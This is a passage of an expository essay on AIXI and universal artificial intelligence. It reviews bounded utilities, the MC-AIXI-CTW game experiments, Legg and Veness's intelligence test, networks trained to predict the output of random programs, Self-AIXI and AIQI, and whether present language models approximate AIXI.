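But a limit does affect what an agent will do. Suppose a rescue robot values saving x lives at x/(1 + x), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Saving a thousand lives is worth about 0.999, and saving a million about 0.999999, so the robot will prefer saving a thousand people for certain to a 99% chance of saving a million. Most people would think this is the wrong choice, but the robot has reasoned correctly from the function its designers gave it. They could choose a function that levels off much later, but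 an AIXI with a function that never levelled off would have no best action.

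## Experiments with programs that approximate AIXI

Nobody can run AIXI, so no experiment can measure how well it plays a game. Researchers can only run programs that keep some of AIXI's ideas and replace the rest with methods that need less computation. Such a program may fail because of the replacements, or succeed because its designers picked replacements that happen to suit the task. Neither result affects what the theorems establish about AIXI.

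Experiments can still answer questions that the theorems leave open. They can show whether AIXI's definition helps in building a working agent, which Sterkenburg's criticisms of the universal predictor gave reason to doubt. They can also show whether a test based on universal intelligence ranks real agents plausibly, and whether ordinary machine learning can come close to universal prediction.

### Trees instead of programs

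*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presented the first approximation of AIXI that an ordinary computer could run, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW. It uses two standard algorithms, one for learning and one for planning.

The learning algorithm is context-tree weighting, the "CTW" in the name. The program writes all actions, observations and rewards as bits, and predicts each bit of the next percept from the bits just before it. Each of its hypotheses is a tree that specifies how far back to look. One small tree, for example, looks only at the last bit if that bit was 1, but at the last two bits if it was 0. It therefore distinguishes three contexts, and in each it counts how often a 0 or a 1 came next. After a zeros and b ones, it estimates the probability of another 1 as

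$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

so three zeros and a single one give 1.5/5 = 0.3.

As in the universal prior, trees with shorter descriptions start with more weight. The small tree takes five bits to describe, so its weight is 1/32. A tree that ignores the past takes one bit, so its weight is 1/2. There are 458,330 trees that look back at most five bits, and MC-AIXI-CTW looked back between 32 and 96 bits, so no computer could evaluate the trees one at a time. Context-tree weighting can calculate the exact weighted average over all the trees in time proportional to the depth, because large trees consist of smaller ones.

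### A sample of futures

AIXI's equation covers every possible future. In one of the test games, the agent moves around a grid of sixteen squares. It has four possible moves and two possible percepts at each step, so twelve steps have 8¹², or about 69 billion, possible futures. MC-AIXI-CTW sampled 500 of them before each move.

The program plans with Monte-Carlo tree search, which had already worked well in programs for the board game Go. For each sample, it picks a move, draws a percept at random from its own predictions, picks another move, and so on. It gives more samples to moves that have led to high rewards, but keeps some for moves it has rarely tried. Beyond the part of the tree it has already built, it chooses moves at random. As the number of samples grows, the estimated values approach those that full planning would give.

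The program differs from AIXI in two other ways. It looks only 2 to 12 steps ahead, which is often too few for the benefits of exploring to appear, so its designers made it act at random some of the time while it was learning. In rock-paper-scissors, about nine in ten of its actions were still random after 10,000 rounds. These experiments therefore hardly tested AIXI's own way of exploring.

### What the program learned

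The program received only strings of bits, some of which stood for rewards, and was not told the rules of any game. After the learning period, Veness and colleagues switched off the random actions and recorded the average reward over 5,000 steps. They state the best possible score only for Kuhn poker, a game with a three-card deck, but the other games below are simple enough that one can work out a maximum or an upper limit from their rules.

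| Game | Steps of experience | Average reward | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Noughts and crosses, random opponent | 500,000 | 0.60 | below 0.67 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.056 |

The tiger score is above the maximum because of luck in the test period, and the poker score because of rounding.

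In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that after winning a round with rock it always plays rock again. Every choice earns zero on average against random play, but scissors has a one in three chance of losing to rock, and the agent can then play paper and be certain to win the next round. Playing scissors until it loses, then paper once, earns an average of 0.25 per round. MC-AIXI-CTW earned that much, so it had learned to risk losing one round in order to win the next.

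Veness and colleagues also measured how much planning contributed. They replaced the tree search with a simpler planner, which compares the possible first moves and assumes random play afterwards. The change made the largest difference in a harder version of the tiger game, where a tiger waits behind one door and gold behind another. The reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door, 30 for finding the gold, and −1 for listening, which identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. The agent starts in a chair, can hear the tiger only while seated, and must stand up before opening a door. The program averaged 3.97 with tree search and −0.97 with the simpler planner. In rock-paper-scissors the scores were 0.25 and 0.20, and in the other six games they differed by at most 0.03. Veness and colleagues concluded that most of their games depended less on planning than on learning an accurate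 model.

The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent could see only the walls around it and any food or ghosts in a straight line, and could smell food nearby. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. Each step takes 26 bits to record, so the program's 96-bit memory held less than four steps. The program also planned only four steps ahead. These limits probably explain much of the erratic behaviour.

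### Where the trees fall short

Veness and colleagues acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW will do badly in any environment that no tree of limited depth predicts well, and that it could not cope with real images or sound. It also cannot learn some very simple patterns. Suppose a reward arrives at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, whatever the agent does. A short program can print this sequence, so AIXI would soon predict it. On the 4 × 4 grid, MC-AIXI-CTW remembers only 24 steps. Once the rewards are further apart than that, it remembers no reward when the next one is due, and can only estimate how often a reward follows 24 steps without one.

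The five million rounds of poker are also weak evidence of how much experience AIXI would need, because a tree has to learn what happens in each context separately, whereas a program can apply one rule to all of them.

The good scores are weak evidence about AIXI for a similar reason. In most of these games, the next percept depends on the last few steps, a kind of pattern that context trees describe well. The program succeeded by preferring simple hypotheses and searching through possible futures, but it did not need hypotheses about every computable world. An engineer who had never heard of AIXI could have combined the same two algorithms. Veness and colleagues combined them because they wanted to approximate AIXI, and the result matched or beat two earlier general learning programs in every game where they could compare them. AIXI's definition therefore helped them design a working agent,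 at least for small problems.

### Testing agents on random programs

Legg and Hutter wanted their definition of intelligence to lead to a practical test. The earlier C-Test does not test exploration, because its letter sequences require only prediction. Preparing it also took a lot of computation, because calculating the complexity of a sequence that needs a 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs.

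In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) avoided this calculation by choosing programs at random, symbol by symbol. A program one bit longer is half as likely to come up, so a plain average of an agent's rewards already gives simple environments more weight.

They wrote the environments in BF, a language with eight symbols, and added a ninth that produces a random value. For example, the program `,..` reads the agent's action and writes it twice, first as the reward and then as the observation. In this environment the agent only has to find out which action has the highest number. They gave every program 1,000 steps of computation per cycle and discarded those that ran for longer. They also ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. Leike and Hutter point out that reversing the rewards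 turns a very low score into a very high one, so an agent would need as much skill to get either.

Legg and Veness tested six agents. One acted at random, one kept track only of the average reward for each action, and three used versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. The sixth was MC-AIXI, the program by Veness and colleagues. With 100,000 cycles in each environment, the agents ranked in the order they expected, with the random agent last and MC-AIXI first. With fewer cycles, MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, because its more complex model took longer to learn. When Legg and Veness gave MC-AIXI more simulated futures to plan with, its score rose consistently.

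The ranking stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed details of the language, such as the number of symbols on its tape. This slightly eases the worry that the results depend on the choice of universal machine, but they admit that they had tried only one basic machine. The dogmatic priors in Leike and Hutter's proofs also show that small changes can have large effects if they are chosen for that purpose.

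Simple environments dominate the test. Almost 40% of the sampled programs had ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness say that programs with fewer than five make dull environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes a similar criticism of the measure itself. Almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, yet those with 100 bits or fewer almost completely determine an agent's score. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) point out that one could restrict the measure to a smaller set of environments or use a prior that also accounts for running time. Either change would make a test more practical, but the new choice would need its own justification.

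### People against a table

Legg and Veness did not test people, but Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did in the same year, using a different test that also drew on the idea of universal intelligence. Its environments had three, six or nine states with random connections between them, and reward and punishment moved through the states along a fixed random path. According to Legg and Veness, people did no better than simple Q-learning, which only updates a table of expected rewards.

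If this test measured intelligence in the ordinary sense, people should have won easily. Legg and Veness suspect that the random structure of the environments favoured the program, since people are good at using meaningful patterns and these environments had none. The test also departed from Legg and Hutter's definition because it drew on a small class of environments instead of all computable ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that particular test than against universal intelligence.

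Legg and Hutter suspected that the human brain is too specialised to get an especially high score, so they could have accepted a poor result for people as a discovery about people rather than as evidence against their definition. But if no result could count against a measure, results that look right don't support it either. There is some reason to trust human intelligence tests because their scores agree with other signs of ability, such as success at school. Comparable evidence for Legg and Hutter's definition would be people clearly outscoring a table of expected rewards on a test close to that definition. Legg and Veness's ranking of six programs is a much weaker check, and they say that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct.

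### Teaching networks to predict any program

Context trees are a fixed class of hypotheses. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to get closer to Solomonoff's predictor by training neural networks on the output of random programs:

1. Choose a program at random, so that short programs come up more often.
2. Run it on a universal machine, with limits on its running time and the length of its output.
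3. Train the network to predict each symbol of the output from the symbols before it, with a penalty that depends on how surprising the true symbol was.
4. Repeat with new programs.

The network never receives the programs or their lengths, but it can still learn the universal prior because the prior determines how often each continuation occurs. For example, in the toy programming language from the section on No-Free-Lunch theorems, outputs that begin with 00 continue with another 0 five times out of six. A network trained on these outputs minimizes its average penalty by predicting 0 with probability 5/6, as Solomonoff's method would for this language.

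Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that this kind of training leads to Solomonoff's predictor in the limit, if the network can represent the right predictions and training can find them. They call these assumptions unrealistic, so they also ran experiments with standard network designs, including transformers, the type used in today's language models.

In one experiment, context trees generated the data. Context-tree weighting gives the best possible predictions for such data, so the researchers could compare the networks with a known optimum. On sequences of 256 symbols, the largest networks matched it. They had learned to predict as if they were averaging over an enormous number of hypotheses, without being programmed to. Larger networks also did better than smaller ones on data from a universal machine, and large transformers trained on these data transferred what they had learned to other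 prediction tasks.

These results are closer to AIXI's theory than the games are, since the training data can come from any program within the limits. But nobody can calculate Solomonoff's predictions exactly, so the experiments cannot show how far the networks' predictions are from them. The experiments also test only prediction, and an agent has to choose actions as well.

### Choosing actions by prediction

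In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues, including Hutter, proposed Self-AIXI, an agent designed to choose good actions using prediction, without searching through future plans. It predicts its own behaviour as well as its environment's. For each action, it estimates how much reward will follow if it takes that action now and then behaves as it usually does, and it takes the action with the highest estimate.

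Suppose action L gives a reward of 1, and action R gives nothing the first time but 10 if the agent repeats it immediately. The agent looks two steps ahead and predicts from experience that it will choose R next with probability 1/20. Choosing R now is then worth 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45, while choosing L is worth 1 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.95, so it chooses L. But if it chooses R by chance, it sees that a second R will give 10 at once, and chooses it. After this has happened a few times, the agent predicts that it will always follow one R with another. Choosing R now is then worth 10, so the agent starts to choose it deliberately and has found a two-step plan without comparing any plans.

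*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan in a similar way, since they plan without knowing which strategy they will follow. Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's. Meulemans and colleagues explain that this convergence requires the agent's hypotheses about itself to include its own policy, which reflective oracles make possible. Cole Wyeth later pointed out that Catt and colleagues' proof also relied on unjustified assumptions.

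Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, removed those assumptions by having Self-AIXI occasionally act at random. They also defined AIQI, an agent that predicts its total future reward directly from its history and the action it is considering, without a model of its environment. Most practical reinforcement learning works without a model, but every earlier agent with a proof of optimality in general environments used one.

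Kim and Lee proved that AIQI's expected reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible and stays there, as long as its hypotheses include the true pattern of rewards. Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can do this for every margin below a quarter. AIQI is not deterministic because it never stops taking occasional random actions, which permanently reduce its reward by a small amount. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, Kim and Lee's theorem requires it to act at random at most once in 2,000 steps, so coming within the margin can take a very long time. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, a reward appears only after six "down" actions in a row, and an agent that relied on random actions to find it would need about 4 × 10²¹ steps.

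Kim and Lee also compared a computable version of AIQI with MC-AIXI-CTW in rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. Both programs used context trees and played each game with eight different random seeds. AIQI did better for the same computing time because it does not have to simulate futures. The comparison measures speed rather than the best score each program can reach. MC-AIXI-CTW had only 200 simulations per move in rock-paper-scissors, though it had earlier played nearly perfectly with 5,000, and its runs stopped after 10,000 steps. Kim and Lee note that it can reach optimal scores with far more computation.

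AIXI can work out how to play better than a player it has watched, an ability AIQI lacks. Suppose both agents watch a player whose safe opening move always earns 1/3. A bold opening earns 1 if the player follows it up correctly and 0 otherwise, and the player succeeds only one time in six. AIQI learns that the bold opening has earned 1/6 on average, so it prefers the safe one. AIXI would learn the rules from the same games and could work out that it can follow up the bold opening correctly every time. This ability is a plausible sign of intelligence, and here it depends on having a model and planning with it.

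### Present AI systems as evidence

Developers of large language models first train a network to predict enormous amounts of text and other data, then usually train it further with rewards. Genewein and colleagues argue that the first stage approximates universal prediction. Their argument relies on the fact that better predictions allow data to be stored in fewer bits. A letter that a predictor expects with probability 1/2 takes one bit to store, while one of 26 equally likely letters takes 4.7. Training a network to predict well is therefore the same as training it to compress well, and the best possible compression of varied data would have to use whatever regularities the data contain. A related 2026 paper by Genewein, Hutter and others, *Algorithmic compression via pretrained neural networks*, develops this view.

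A predictor would need planning and decision-making to become an agent like AIXI. The results on Self-AIXI and AIQI suggest that a good enough predictor could also do most of the planning and decision-making. Genewein and colleagues consider this some support for the idea that present methods could achieve a lot, but they say their arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. They note that today's models still have trouble learning continuously, handling very long contexts and planning reliably.

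AIXI starts with no experience, so it should be compared with a training method. A finished language model has already been trained on a large part of the internet, and Genewein and colleagues say it should be compared with an AIXI that has received the same data.

Systems trained in this way are now very capable. Genewein and colleagues mention one that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. But Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, concede that modern AI is "not mainly driven by Universal AI theory", so the success of these systems is not strong evidence that the theory is a useful guide. Developers found what worked largely by trial and error, and the theory did not specify which networks to use or how much data they would need.

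The theory deserves some credit for foresight. In 2006, long before large language models, Hutter set up a prize for compressing text from Wikipedia, because he thought that compressing text well requires something like understanding it. Grau-Moya and colleagues trace the prize to Solomonoff's theory. The later success of systems trained to predict text fits this view well, but it also fits less ambitious explanations. One is that human writing contains a great deal of knowledge and large networks are good at absorbing it. On that explanation, the systems succeed because people had already worked out much of what they learn, and a preference for short programs has little to do with it.

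Calling these systems approximations of AIXI adds little by itself, because by Sterkenburg's argument any computable predictor is one. Confirmed predictions that don't follow from the less ambitious explanations would be stronger evidence. For example, the universal prior would be a good explanation if networks trained only on the output of random programs then learned human languages or science much faster than untrained networks. The transfer that Grau-Moya and colleagues found is a first step towards such a result.

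Current systems are also relevant to whether AIXI would be intelligent, but only for people who judge intelligence by behaviour. Someone who calls a language model intelligent because of the range of problems it solves has little reason to deny that AIXI, which would solve more, is intelligent. Someone who thinks that a language model manipulates symbols without understanding them will say the same about AIXI. And someone who thinks that intelligence means finding good shortcuts can consistently call the language model intelligent but not AIXI, because only the model has to work with limited computation.
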